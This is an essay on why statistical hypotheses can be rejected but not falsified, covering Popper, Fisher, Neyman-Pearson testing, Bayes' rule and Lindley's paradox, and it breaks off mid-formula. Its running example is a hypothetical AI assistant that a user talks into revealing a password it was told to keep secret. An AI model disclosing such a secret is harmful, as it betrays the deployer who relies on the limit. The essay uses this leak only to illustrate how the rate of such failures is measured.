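# Why statistical hypotheses can be rejected but not falsified, and what this means for tests of AI systems

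## Universal claims, statistical hypotheses and how a test rejects one

An observation falsifies a claim if the claim logically excludes that observation. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made the idea famous, held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. But much of what scientists and engineers want to know is how often something happens, and a claim about frequency does not exclude observations in this way. Researchers use statistical tests for such claims, and reject a hypothesis when the data would be improbable if it were true. Rejecting a hypothesis is weaker than falsifying it, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The difference matters for AI systems because most claims about their behavior are about rates.

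Take an AI assistant that holds a password and must keep it from users. Its developer makes two claims:

- The assistant never reveals the password.
- The assistant reveals the password in at most 1% of conversations.

Then, in conversation 212, a user talks the assistant into revealing it. The "never" claim is finished. Logicians call the inference that finishes it *modus tollens*:

1. If the assistant never reveals the password, then it does not reveal it in conversation 212.
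2. It reveals the password in conversation 212.
3. Therefore it is false that the assistant never reveals the password.

If the two premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Anyone who accepts that the leak happened has to give up the claim, even if ten thousand earlier conversations had no leak. The developer can still dispute premise 2 by arguing that the leak didn't happen (perhaps the log is corrupt, or the string on the screen was an old password). Mayo and Cox (2006), in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, make the general point that a prediction may fail because a background assumption is false, not because the hypothesis is.

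The same argument does not work on the 1% claim. Its first premise would have to be "if the assistant reveals the password in at most 1% of conversations, then it does not reveal it in conversation 212". That premise is false, because an assistant that leaks in 1% of conversations may leak in conversation 212. We can only say that it *very probably* does not leak in that conversation. This weaker premise and the observed leak do not logically imply that the rate is above 1%. Further leaks make the 1% claim harder to believe, but no finite sample contradicts it.

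### Three kinds of claim

"The assistant never reveals the password" is a universal claim, meaning a claim that every case of a kind has some property. "The assistant can reveal the password" is an existential claim, meaning a claim that at least one case exists. Conversation 212 refutes the universal claim and proves the existential one, because each is the negation of the other.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose theory of testing is still the standard one, noticed that questions about existence are a special case. In a footnote to *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they remark that drawing a black ball from a bag answers with certainty whether the bag contains one. Drawing only white balls does not answer the question until the bag is empty.

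The claim that an assistant never reveals the password has an open domain, because it also covers conversations that users have yet to hold, in wordings that nobody has tried. A record of clean conversations, however long, does not entail that the next one will be clean, so an observer can refute a universal claim over an open domain but cannot prove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives two standard examples. Nobody can conclusively verify that all swans are white, and nobody can definitively show that unicorns do not exist, since failing to see one in one place leaves open that there is one somewhere else. The asymmetry disappears if the domain is closed. "The assistant did not reveal the password in any of these 500 logged conversations" is also a universal claim, but a reader can prove it by reading all 500.

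The 1% claim is a statistical hypothesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) defines as a general statement that determines a probability for each possible sample. The developer means that each conversation has at most a 1% chance of a leak, and that chance is a property of the process that produced the log. A sixth leak would contradict a claim that the assistant leaked in at most 1% of 500 particular conversations, because 1% of 500 is 5. But six or seven leaks in 500 conversations are quite ordinary for a process with a 1% chance of a leak in each.

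### The test with 500 conversations

After enough leaks, though, a sensible person stops believing the 1% claim. In a statistical test, researchers decide before seeing the data how many leaks are enough to reject it.

Suppose the tester will run 500 independent conversations, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chance of a leak in another, and will count the leaks. If the rate is θ, the probability of exactly k leaks follows the binomial formula:

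P(k) = C(500, k) · θ^k · (1 − θ)^(500 − k)

Here C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 500 conversations contain the leaks. With θ = 0.01, the tester should expect about 5 leaks, give or take 2 or so.

The tester next chooses an error level, α, which is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting a true hypothesis. It is usually 5%. She then finds the lowest threshold that keeps that probability at or below α. At a leak rate of 1%, the probability of 9 or more leaks is 6.7%, which is too high, but the probability of 10 or more is 3.1%. She therefore rejects the 1% claim only if she sees 10 or more leaks. Because leaks come in whole numbers, no threshold gives exactly 5%, so the test is a little stricter than α requires.

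The hypothesis was that the true rate is at most 1%, and the calculation used exactly 1%. This is valid because 1% is the worst case. The hypothesis also allows a rate of 0.5%, for example, but the chance of 10 or more leaks would then be only about 0.03%. A limit on this chance that holds at 1% therefore holds for every rate the hypothesis allows. Neyman and Pearson call such a hypothesis composite, and call one that fixes every probability simple. Their theory allows "at most" hypotheses. Mayo and Cox point out that in the older style of testing, which comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, the hypothesis under test has to name an exact value.

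If the count is 12, the test rejects the hypothesis. The tester can also report a p-value, which is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Here that is the probability of 12 or more leaks at a rate of 1%, which is about 0.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy equivalently defines the p-value as the lowest error level at which the tester could still have rejected the hypothesis with these data. People often confuse the p-value with the error level because both are small percentages that concern the tail of the same distribution. The tester sets the error level at 5% before the test and it stays there whatever the result, while the p-value depends on the count. A count of 9 leaks would have given a p-value of 6.7%, and 14 would have given less than 0.1%.

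Mayo and Cox list three possible explanations for a p-value of 0.5%. The hypothesis may be false, the basis of the test may be flawed, or the result may be due to extreme chance. Such flaws often arise because the observations were not independent, for example because one user tried the same successful trick 12 times. Good design can make a flaw unlikely, but it cannot rule out chance.

A tester who follows the rule can make two kinds of error. An error of the first kind, or type I error, is rejecting the 1% claim when the true rate is 1% or less. An error of the second kind, or type II error, is failing to reject it when the true rate is higher. The error level limits only the probability of a type I error. The chance of avoiding a type II error is the test's power, the probability that it rejects the hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. If the true rate is 2%, the power is about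 54%, so the test misses the excess nearly half the time. At a true rate of 3%, the power is about 93%.

The tester can buy more power by lowering the threshold, and she pays for it in false rejections. The exact binomial figures for 500 conversations are these:

| Reject at | Probability of rejecting if the true rate is 1% | if it is 2% | if it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more leaks | 6.7% | 67% | 96% |
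| 10 or more | 3.1% | 54% | 93% |
| 11 or more | 1.3% | 42% | 89% |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | 30% | 82% |

A tester who insists on an error level of 1% has to use the bottom row, and then she misses a rate of 2% in 70% of tests. With the sample size fixed, she can make one kind of error rarer only by making the other more common. Neyman and Pearson compare this to an old problem of Laplace's, the number of judges' votes that a court should require for a conviction. Mathematics does not determine whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. That depends on the punishment and on the danger that released criminals pose. For the assistant, which error is worse depends on what the password opens and on how much is lost by holding back a product that was within its limit.

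### What the error level describes

The 5% is the chance that the test rejects a hypothesis if that hypothesis is true, not the chance that a given rejection is mistaken. Confusing the two is a serious error.

If a testing firm applies the ten-leak rule to 1,000 assistants that all leak at a rate of exactly 1%, the rule rejects the 1% claim for about 31 of them, and every one of those rejections is an error. If the assistants all leak at a rate of 3% instead, the rule rejects the claim for about 933 of them, and none of those rejections is an error. The rule and its error level are the same in both cases, so the chance that a particular rejection is mistaken can't be determined from the error level alone. The error level guarantees only that, among assistants for which the 1% claim is true, the rule will reject it in no more than 5% of tests in the long run.

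Neyman and Pearson wrote that their rule "tells us nothing as to whether in a particular case H is true", where H is the hypothesis. The p-value does not show this either, because it is also a probability of data on the assumption that the hypothesis holds. Sprenger (2013) writes in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference* that the biggest problem with p-values is arguably that they are misread, and that many researchers take a p-value below 0.001 to mean that the hypothesis has a probability below 0.001. To find the probability that a rejected hypothesis is true, one also needs to know how believable it was before the test, which neither the rule nor the p-value provides.

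### Fisher against Neyman and Pearson

A rejection does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true, and the founders of statistical testing disagreed bitterly about what it does mean.

For Neyman and Pearson, rejecting a hypothesis means acting on a rule. They gave up the hope of learning from probability alone whether each separate hypothesis is true, and instead looked for rules of behaviour by which "we shall not be too often wrong". A developer who adopts the policy "hold back the release at 10 or more leaks" can use their theory to work out how often that policy will hold back an assistant that is within the limit and, from the test's power, how often it will catch one that leaks at 3%.

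Fisher thought this missed the purpose of research, because he took a rejection to be evidence about the hypothesis being tested. In a passage Sprenger quotes from his 1956 book, Fisher says that after a very improbable result, either an exceptionally rare chance has occurred or the theory is not true. The smaller the p-value, the stronger the grounds for disbelief. His best-known example, described in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), is a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. In a simplified version with five cups, someone who is guessing has a 1 in 32 chance, about 3%, of getting all five right. The chance of 10 or more leaks at a rate of 1% is almost the same, and Fisher would have read the first result as evidence against guessing and the second as evidence against the 1% claim.

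He did not think one such result was enough. In 1926 he wrote that a scientific fact counts as experimentally established only if a properly designed experiment "rarely fails" to reach the 5% level (quoted in *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing*, 2023). By that standard, a single run with 12 leaks is a reason to repeat the test.

By 1955 Fisher was complaining in print that others had reinterpreted his tests as a kind of acceptance procedure. *R.A. Fisher* (2017) reproduces the summary of that paper, which lists "errors of the second kind" among the phrases that had misled mathematicians without contact with the natural sciences. His objection to power had some merit. The probability of a type II error depends on which alternative is true, and the hypothesis under test does not specify that. A test therefore has no single power, and the leak test has 93% power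 against a rate of 3% but only about 5% against a rate of 1.1%. Neyman answered in 1956 that a purely probabilistic theory of tests requires alternatives and the probabilities of both kinds of error.

Neyman seems to have had the better of this exchange, and the leak test shows why. A perverse rule could reject the exact hypothesis that the rate is 1% when there are 0 or 1 leaks. It would reject a true hypothesis 4.0% of the time, so it meets the 5% level just as the sensible rule does. But if the true rate is 3%, the perverse rule rejects about four times in a million. Only the alternatives explain what is wrong with this rule, because the tester is worried about *high* rates. Fisher replied that an experienced experimenter already knows which discrepancy interests him, but in saying so he conceded that the experimenter has alternatives in mind and just doesn't write them down.

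Fisher's tables had made 5% and 1% the customary error levels, but he later mocked the idea of a fixed level in an attack on Neyman and Pearson, writing that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for all occasions. Neyman and Pearson had recommended no standard level and left the investigator to balance the two types of error. Lehmann (1993), who lays out this history in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, therefore finds Fisher's criticism surprising. He concludes that the two theories complement each other in their main practical aspects.

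That is about right for the leak test. Both schools would count the same 12 leaks and compute the same tail probability. A follower of Neyman and Pearson would then report that the rule, fixed in advance at the 5% level, rejected the 1% claim. A follower of Fisher would report a p-value of 0.005, call it strong evidence against the claim, and repeat the experiment. Neither could say that the leaks contradict the 1% claim, as the observation in conversation 212 contradicts the "never" claim. Fisher always leaves open the possibility that the result was a rare chance event, and Neyman and Pearson accept from the start that their rule will reject the claim in up to 5% of the tests in which it is true.

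## Why no finite sample contradicts a statistical hypothesis

If the assistant revealed the password in all 500 conversations, nobody would go on believing that it leaks at most 1% of the time. Yet even this log does not contradict the claim. The argument runs as follows:

1. An observation falsifies a hypothesis only if the hypothesis logically excludes that observation.
2. If the rate is strictly between 0 and 1 and the trials are independent, every finite sequence of results has a positive probability.
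3. A hypothesis does not exclude a result to which it gives a positive probability.
4. Therefore no finite sequence of results falsifies a hypothesis of this kind.

Premise 1 is just the definition of falsifying. Premise 2 is arithmetic. A particular sequence of n conversations, k of them with leaks, has the probability

θ^k · (1 − θ)^(n − k)

If θ is strictly between 0 and 1, this probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive. For example, at a rate of 1%, the probability of 500 leaks in 500 conversations is 0.01^500, or 10^-1000, which is extremely small but still positive.

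Premise 3 depends on what a probability is. Anyone who gives an outcome some chance, however small, accepts that it can happen. An assistant could, without contradiction, have a 1% chance of leaking each time and leak 500 times in a row. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2007) makes the same point in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?* about a coin with a 50% chance of heads on each toss, which is logically consistent with every finite run of heads and tails. The developer claimed a rate of "at most 1%". To contradict that claim, a sample would have to contradict every rate it covers, and no sample contradicts even the rate of 1%.

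Under a hypothesis of independent trials, any conversation may or may not contain a leak, whatever happened in the others. Suppose instead that a bug makes the assistant leak in every hundredth conversation and in no others. The rate is also 1%, but two leaks in a row would falsify this hypothesis, because it is a universal claim about which conversations in the log have leaks.

### Popper's problem of decidability

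Popper saw this difficulty in 1934, and it threatened his account of science. If a scientific theory has to exclude some possible observation, and probability hypotheses exclude none, then much successful physics is not science. He called the question of how to decide about such hypotheses the problem of decidability.

His example was a coin that we assume is fair but that lands the same way on every toss. In practice, he wrote, we would give up the hypothesis and treat it as falsified, but logically it would not be, because we only ever see a finite run, and even the most lopsided finite run has a probability above zero. If the coin is fair and we toss it long enough, we should expect such runs. About one block of ten tosses in every 1,024 will be all heads.

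No number of repetitions can contradict a statistical hypothesis, even if every one gives a lopsided run. Popper pointed out that many lopsided runs, laid end to end, are one longer lopsided run, so the argument about a single run applies to them too. The repetition that Fisher asked for can still make a hypothesis much harder to believe.

Popper also saw that a hypothesis nobody can contradict can be used to explain anything. He imagined someone who claims that particles move at random and that their apparent conformity to the law of gravity is an accident. Such an accident is extremely improbable in any given period, but we should expect it to happen at some point in a long enough history, and no observation rules out that we live in a period when it is happening. Popper regarded such explanations as metaphysics.

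Briggs and Zaretzki (2009), in *Induction and Falsifiability in Statistics*, agree that nobody can falsify a probability statement, and they complain that Popper named the difficulty and "left it at that". This is unfair to Popper, who went on to propose that scientists adopt a rule of treating sufficiently improbable events as excluded. He needed this rule only because the hypotheses themselves exclude nothing, so in proposing it he conceded the argument above.

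### When the probability is exactly zero

Premise 2 covers only rates strictly between 0 and 1. At a rate of exactly 0, the formula gives probability 0 to every sequence that contains a leak. If a rate of 0 means that a leak cannot happen, a single leak falsifies it. But no number of leaks would contradict a rate of one in a trillion. The two hypotheses differ in falsifiability even though both lead us to expect no leaks in any feasible test, and a developer would be equally happy with either for most purposes.

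A hypothesis can also exclude results by setting a highest possible value. The hypothesis that an ordinary die is fair excludes rolling a 7, and a model on which the assistant's response time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 seconds excludes a response that takes 11 seconds. Such a model gives probability 0 to any value above its limit, so if one occurs, the model is false. Briggs and Zaretzki present this argument and accept that it is valid, but their claim that probability models never exclude values in this way is too strong.

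Still, the slow response refutes only the limit. "No response takes longer than 10 seconds" is a universal claim that accompanies the statistical one, and the modeller can move the limit to 12 seconds and keep the assumption that all times within it are equally likely. Many standard models have no limit to refute. The normal distribution, or bell curve, gives a positive probability to every interval of values, including negative response times if we use it to model response times.

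With continuous measurements, probability 0 doesn't mean impossibility, although we have treated it that way so far, as Briggs and Zaretzki's argument does. Under the 10-second model, the probability that the response time falls in an interval is the interval's length in seconds divided by 10. For an interval of a tenth of a second that is 1%, and for a thousandth of a second it is 0.01%. A single exact time has no length, so its probability is 0, but the response will take some exact time. If probability 0 meant impossibility, any response would falsify the model, and we would know that the model was false before measuring anything.

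The model gives probability 0 to a response time of exactly 11 seconds and to one of exactly 4.27 seconds, but only the 11-second response refutes it. Every interval around 4.27, however narrow, has a positive probability, while a narrow interval around 11 has probability 0. Each reading on a real clock covers an interval of times. A clock that rounds to the nearest millisecond shows 4.270 for any time within half a millisecond of 4.27 seconds, and the model gives that reading a probability of 0.01%. The model therefore gives a positive probability to every recordable reading within its range, and premise 3 applies as before.

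Premise 3 therefore holds in only one direction. If a hypothesis gives a result positive probability, it does not exclude that result, but it can give a result probability 0 without excluding it. We also have to know which outcomes the hypothesis treats as possible. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) distinguishes probability 0 from impossibility in its definitions. Under the strictest definition, a hypothesis is falsifiable if some method can refute it and that method's conclusions are guaranteed to be true. A weaker definition requires only that the method avoid error with probability one.

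A single leak does not contradict even a claimed leak rate of exactly 0, if "rate" means the proportion of leaks in an endless run of conversations. An assistant that leaks in conversation 212 and never again has a rate of 0, because one leak divided by an ever larger number of conversations shrinks toward 0. A developer who wants a claim that a single leak would refute should say that the assistant "never" leaks, not that it leaks "at a rate of zero".

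An infinite run of trials would distinguish one leak rate from another. According to the law of large numbers, if trials are independent and each has the same chance θ of a leak, the proportion of leaks converges to θ with probability 1. So the probability that the proportion converges to 1% is 1 if the rate is 1%, and 0 if the rate is 3%. Briggs and Zaretzki quote the statistician Philip Dawid, who suggests that we could regard the model of a fair coin as falsified if the limiting proportion of heads were not one half. They reply that the argument is valid but that nobody will live to see the limit.

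They are right, and living longer would not help, because any finite run of results is compatible with any limiting proportion. If the assistant leaks in its first 500 conversations and in none of the next 49,500, the proportion of leaks is exactly 1%, and it could stay close to 1% forever. Popper also noticed that these hypotheses imply no deadline for an outcome to occur. If a coin has some chance of heads and some chance of tails, we should expect both to turn up eventually, but we can never say that tails is overdue.

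Even an infinite sequence of trials might not contradict a hypothesis about a rate. If "rate" means the limiting proportion, a sequence with a different limit does contradict the hypothesis. But if it means the chance in each trial, a fair coin could land heads forever. That sequence has probability 0, but so does every other infinite sequence of tosses, and one of them has to occur, so probability 0 doesn't make a sequence impossible.

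### "If H, then probably not E"

A tester may not care about contradiction. She may be content to conclude that the hypothesis is probably false, and for that purpose it seems natural to put "probably" into modus tollens:

1. If H is true, then E probably does not happen.
2. E happens.
3. Therefore H is probably false.

This form of argument is invalid. The best-known counterexample comes from Cohen (1994), in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, who took the idea from the psychologists Paul Pollard and John Richardson:

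1. If a person is an American, then she is probably not a member of Congress.
2. This person is a member of Congress.
3. Therefore she is probably not an American.

The premises are true. Congress has 535 voting members in a country of more than 300 million people, so the chance that a randomly chosen American is one of them is less than 2 in a million. But the conclusion is absurd, because only American citizens can be members.

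We can turn the example into a test like the one for leaks. The hypothesis is that a person is an American, and we reject it if she is a member of Congress. Applied to randomly chosen Americans, this rule wrongly rejects the hypothesis in fewer than two cases in a million, so it meets an error level of 5%, or even 0.001%. However, its power is 0, because no foreigner is a member. Membership is therefore improbable if the hypothesis is true, but impossible if it is false. The three-line argument doesn't include the probability of E if H were false, and without it we can't tell whether E counts for or against H.

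If a fair coin is tossed 100 times, every exact sequence of heads and tails has probability 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. If we accepted the invalid argument, we would therefore conclude that the coin is probably not fair *whatever sequence we observed*. A hundred heads in a row is as probable as any other sequence from a fair coin, but it looks suspicious because a two-headed coin would make it certain. We have no comparable reason to suspect a coin that favors one particular mixed sequence.

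Sober (2002), in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, points out that a theory may give a high probability to each of many independent events and still give a tiny probability to all of them together. In his example, the chance of a double zero on a roulette wheel is 1 in 38, and 3,800 spins produce exactly 100 double zeros, the expected number. Yet the probability of the exact sequence of results is about 10^-201. *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018) likewise warns that outcomes described in detail can easily have very small probabilities without being real anomalies for the hypothesis.

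The leak test avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences with 10 or more leaks. Grouping outcomes does not help with the member of Congress, though, because "is a member of Congress" already groups 535 people together.

A result that is improbable under a hypothesis does not necessarily make the hypothesis improbable, and Sober argues that it need not even be evidence against the hypothesis. He uses an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A man sends his valet to fetch one of his two urns. In the first urn 2% of the balls are white, and in the second 0.0001% are. The man draws a ball from the urn that the valet brings, and it is white. This had a probability of only 2% if the valet brought the first urn, but it was 20,000 times less probable if he brought the second. The white ball is therefore evidence *for* the hypothesis that he brought the first urn.

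In real disputes, people switch from the valid argument to the invalid one. Sober criticizes the biochemist Michael Behe, who argues that natural selection cannot have produced certain complex biochemical systems. If evolutionary theory excluded such systems, their existence would refute it. But on the same page Behe makes the weaker claim that gradual evolution faces greater obstacles as systems get more complex, which at most makes the systems improbable. Sober replies that it doesn't follow that the theory is false or improbable, or even that we have evidence against it. Behe would also have to show how probable the systems would be if an intelligent designer had made them, and he and his allies do not.

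Widaman (2023), in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, disputes the example of the member of Congress, arguing that Pollard, Richardson and Cohen put the "probably" in the wrong place. He says researchers start from a categorical premise, that if the hypothesis is true, the result will not occur. In his view, the uncertainty is in the second premise, that the result *probably* did occur. He gives this argument: every member of Congress is an American; this person is probably not an American, because her passport looks fake; so she is probably not a member of Congress.

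That argument is valid, because if membership implies citizenship, she is at least as likely not to be a member as not to be a citizen. The leak test is different. The tester can read all 12 leaks in the log, so there is no uncertainty about whether they occurred. And the categorical premise that Widaman needs, "if the leak rate is at most 1%, then 500 conversations will not contain 10 or more leaks", is false, because at a rate of 1% they will contain that many about 3% of the time. Widaman grants that a test never gives the probability of the hypothesis, but still thinks it reasonable to reject a hypothesis that makes the data very improbable. Often it is, but the form of the argument alone doesn't justify the rejection.

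### Ordinary falsification is fallible too

A skeptic may think this argument overstates the difference between falsifying and rejecting. Falsification is not certain in practice either, since the log of conversation 212 may be corrupt, or a background assumption may be false instead of the hypothesis.

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued that a theory in physics makes predictions only when combined with other assumptions. As Sober explains in a 2007 paper, the laws of optics do not predict when an eclipse will occur until someone adds the positions of the earth, moon and sun. If the eclipse does not occur when predicted, the astronomer can reject the assumed positions and keep the laws of optics. The philosopher W. V. Quine later went further and held that we can keep any statement if we change enough of our other beliefs. In psychology, Paul Meehl listed what a typical experiment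 relies on besides the core theory. Widaman reproduces his list, which consists of auxiliary theories, assumptions about the measuring instruments, the conditions of the experiment, and the clause "all other things being equal". When the prediction fails, modus tollens shows only that the theory or something on this list is false.

*Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* concludes that people rarely refute an interesting scientific hypothesis by deduction alone, and gives an example from biology. Biologists once held that all infectious agents contain nucleic acid, the material of genes. One infectious agent without nucleic acid would refute this universal claim. When Stanley Prusiner, studying a group of brain diseases, found protein but no nucleic acid in his infectious preparations, he first thought he had made an error. The result persisted, and experiments that transmitted disease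 to animals eventually supported it. It is still logically possible that some nucleic acid escaped detection.

The objection is correct about practice, but the difference remains because it is one of logical form. When an observation falsifies a universal claim, the only doubt is about the premises. If the log is genuine and the string in it is the current password, then "the assistant never reveals the password" is false. Duhem's point doesn't change this, because the failed prediction still contradicts the theory and its auxiliary assumptions taken together, even if we can't tell by logic alone which of them to give up. According to the encyclopedia article *Falsifiability*, Popper also looked for the contradiction in the logical structure alone, apart from questions of method.

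By contrast, the 12 leaks do not contradict the claim that the rate is at most 1%, even if we grant that the log is genuine, the conversations were independent, the tester classified every output correctly and nothing else went wrong. A statistical test has all the problems that Duhem described, and its result may also be due to chance. The tester can reduce her doubt about a single leak by examining it again, for example by trying the leaked password, but examining the 12 leaks again can't rule out that they were bad luck.

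Despite this difference in form, a rejection can deserve more confidence than a falsification, because either can be mistaken and in practice we judge both by their chance of error. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* points out that even routine computation can go wrong, since radiation in space can flip a bit in memory, and engineers respond by repeating the calculation until the chance of error is as small as they like. A tester who saw 500 leaks in 500 independent conversations would have better reason to believe that the leak rate is above 1% than a tester with one suspicious log entry would have to believe that the system leaks at all.

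## The probability that remains for a rejected hypothesis

No finite sample contradicts the 1% claim, so after any test there is still some probability that it is true. Calculating that probability requires both a judgment of how believable the claim was before the test and a rival hypothesis.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Write H for the hypothesis under test, R for its rival, D for the data, and P(D | H) for the probability of D if H is true. The probability that H is true and D occurs equals P(H) · P(D | H), and it also equals P(D) · P(H | D). The same holds for R. Dividing the equation for R by the equation for H removes P(D) and leaves

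P(R | D) / P(H | D) = [P(R) / P(H)] × [P(D | R) / P(D | H)]

The odds of R against H after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under R divided by their probability under H. If H and R are the only candidates and the odds after the test are 25 to 1 for R, then H still has a probability of 1/26.

### Cromwell's rule

The residual probability of H is zero only if P(H) was zero to begin with, or if P(D | H) is zero because the data were impossible under H. The second case is falsification. Under the 1% claim, every possible log of 500 conversations has a positive probability, so the claim's probability after seeing a log can be zero only if it was zero before.

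A person who assigns a hypothesis a probability of exactly zero cannot learn from evidence for it. Cook (2008), in *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, gives the example of a drunk who claims that he can predict coin flips. Anyone who starts with probability zero for this claim will still be at zero after a thousand correct predictions, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Cromwell's rule is the advice not to assign probability zero to anything that is logically possible. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, applies the rule to probability 1, which a claim gets only if it follows logically from what is known.

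Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* also explains this in terms of log odds. Each observation changes the log odds by a finite amount, and certainty lies at infinity, so nobody who starts with finite log odds can reach certainty in a finite number of observations.

Cromwell's rule applies to observations too. The log of conversation 212 might be corrupt, so even the "never" claim strictly keeps a little probability after the leak recorded there.

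### Twelve leaks, 1% against 3%

Suppose the 500 conversations contained 12 leaks, and compare a rate of 1%, the highest that the developer's claim allows, with a rate of 3%. Exactly 12 leaks have a probability of 0.33% at the first rate and 8.3% at the second. The number of ways to arrange the leaks cancels, so the likelihood ratio is

(0.03 / 0.01)^12 × (0.97 / 0.99)^488 ≈ 25

Each leak multiplies the odds in favor of a 3% leak rate by 3, and each clean conversation multiplies them by about 0.98. The 12 leaks alone would raise the odds by a factor of more than 500,000, but the 488 clean conversations cancel most of that increase.

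A tester who thought the two rates equally likely before the test now has odds of 25 to 1 for 3%, which leaves the 1% rate a probability of about 4%. A second tester has seen this developer meet the limit many times and started with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of 1%. Her odds for 3% are now 25/9, or about 2.8 to 1, which leaves the 1% rate a probability of about 26%. The p-value is 0.5% for both testers, about a seventh of the first tester's probability for the 1% rate and about a fiftieth of the second's.

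These numbers differ because the p-value is calculated without a rival rate or prior odds. As Lindley notes, quoting the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, it also includes data that might have happened but did not, such as 13 or 14 leaks. Lindley compares reading the p-value as the probability of the hypothesis to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a lawyer confuses the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence.

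A rejected hypothesis keeps the most probability when the result is just past the threshold. Ten leaks are enough to reject the 1% rate at the 5% level, with a p-value of 3.1%. But the likelihood ratio for 3% over 1% is only 2.7, so the 1% rate still has a probability of 27% if the starting odds were even, and 77% if they were 9 to 1 in its favor. The tester who started at 9 to 1 should therefore reject the claim under the rule but still believe it.

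The rival rate that fits the 12 leaks best is the observed rate, 2.4%. The leaks are 35 times as likely under that rate as under the 1% rate. So if the 1% rate and a single rival start out equally probable, the 1% rate still has a probability of at least 1/36, or 2.8%, whichever rival we choose.

However, the developer claimed "at most 1%", and rates well below 1% fit the leaks much worse than 1% does. If we give the claim a prior probability of 50%, spread evenly over rates from 0 to 1%, and spread the other 50% evenly over rates from 1% to 5%, the claim's probability falls to about 0.8%, which is close to the p-value. Sprenger notes that p-values and residual probabilities are often related for one-sided claims like this one, and diverge for claims about an exact value. The near match still depends on the prior. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 in the claim's favor, its probability falls to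 about 6.5%.

A medical example in Sprenger shows how far the prior can outweigh the test. A blood donor tests positive for HIV on a test that gives the correct result 99% of the time, in a population where 0.01% of people are infected. If he is healthy, the probability of a positive result is only 1%, so a significance test at the 1% level rejects "healthy". The likelihood ratio for infection is 99, but the prior odds against it were 9,999 to 1, so the probability that he is healthy is still about 99%.

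### How fast the remainder shrinks

If the runs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the residual probability falls roughly exponentially. This is what happens to the 1% rate, with 3% as the only rival, if every run of 500 conversations contains 12 leaks:

| Conversations | Leaks | Likelihood ratio for 3% | Residual probability from even odds | From 9 to 1 for the 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
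| 500 | 12 | 25 | 3.8% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 630 | 0.16% | 1.4% |
| 1,500 | 36 | 16,000 | 0.006% | 0.06% |
| 2,500 | 60 | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 9 in 10 million |

The two testers' odds always differ by a factor of nine, but after 1,500 conversations the difference would have no practical importance. Lindley uses this kind of convergence to defend personal probabilities in science. He argues that scientists start with different opinions but come to agree as data accumulate, and that this consensus is what looks like objectivity.

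A tester who reports only that the test rejected the claim loses much of this benefit. Pollanen (2026) points out in *The Certainty Bound* that the likelihood ratio of a bare rejection is the power divided by the error level. For the ten-leak rule, that is 93.3% divided by 3.1%, or 30. Power cannot exceed 100%, so at an error level of 5% a bare rejection never has a likelihood ratio above 20, however many conversations the tester runs. If one in ten of the hypotheses a field tests at that level is false, at least 31% of its rejections will be mistaken. Reporting the count removes the limit on the likelihood ratio, and lowering the error level raises it. Genome-wide studies use an error level of 5 in 100 million for this reason.

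### Lindley's paradox

If the error level is fixed and the sample is large enough, a result that rejects a hypothesis can even be evidence *for* it. Lindley described this in 1957, and it is now called Lindley's paradox.

Suppose a tester gives a probability of one half to the hypothesis that the leak rate is exactly 1%, and spreads the other half evenly over all rates from 0 to 10%. In each row below, the count is about two and a half standard deviations above what the hypothesis predicts (2.7 in the first row). The two-sided p-value, which counts surprisingly low results as well as high ones, is between 1% and 2% in every row, so a test at the 5% level always rejects the hypothesis.

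| Conversations | Leaks | Observed rate | Residual probability of "exactly 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11 | 2.2% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 125 | 1.25% | 66% |
| 1 million | 10,250 | 1.025% | 95% |
| 100 million | 1,002,500 | 1.0025% | 99.4% |

In the last row, the observed rate is a poor fit for 1%, given such a large sample. But it is a far worse fit for 2%, 5% or nearly any other rate to which the rival hypothesis gives weight. The rival spreads its weight over many rates, so little of it falls on rates that fit the data well. More generally, the paradox is that for any error level α, there is a sample size at which a result can be significant at that level while the rejected hypothesis keeps a probability of at least 1 − α.

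Sprenger objects that the Bayesian side of the calculation is suspect too. The paradox depends on giving half of one's belief to a rate of exactly 1%, which is strange because that rate is hardly more believable than 1.001%. The objection is sound for leak rates, because nobody thinks that a language model leaks at a rate of exactly 1%.

Lindley's paradox matters more where an exact value is a serious possibility, as with a physical constant. It also shows that the meaning of "significant at 5%" depends on the sample size, which was Lindley's complaint. In a sample of 100 million, a p-value of 1% is weak evidence that anything of practical interest is wrong.

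### When the set-up may be broken

In the table of repeated runs, the residual probability fell to 1 in 10 million, but that calculation assumed that the test worked. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that the set-up is broken, and that a broken set-up would produce the same data whatever the true leak rate. For example, the program that counts leaks might also count an old password.

Let a be the probability of the data if the set-up works and the rate is 3%, b their probability if it works and the rate is 1%, and q their probability if it is broken. The likelihood ratio for 3% becomes

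(0.99a + 0.01q) / (0.99b + 0.01q)

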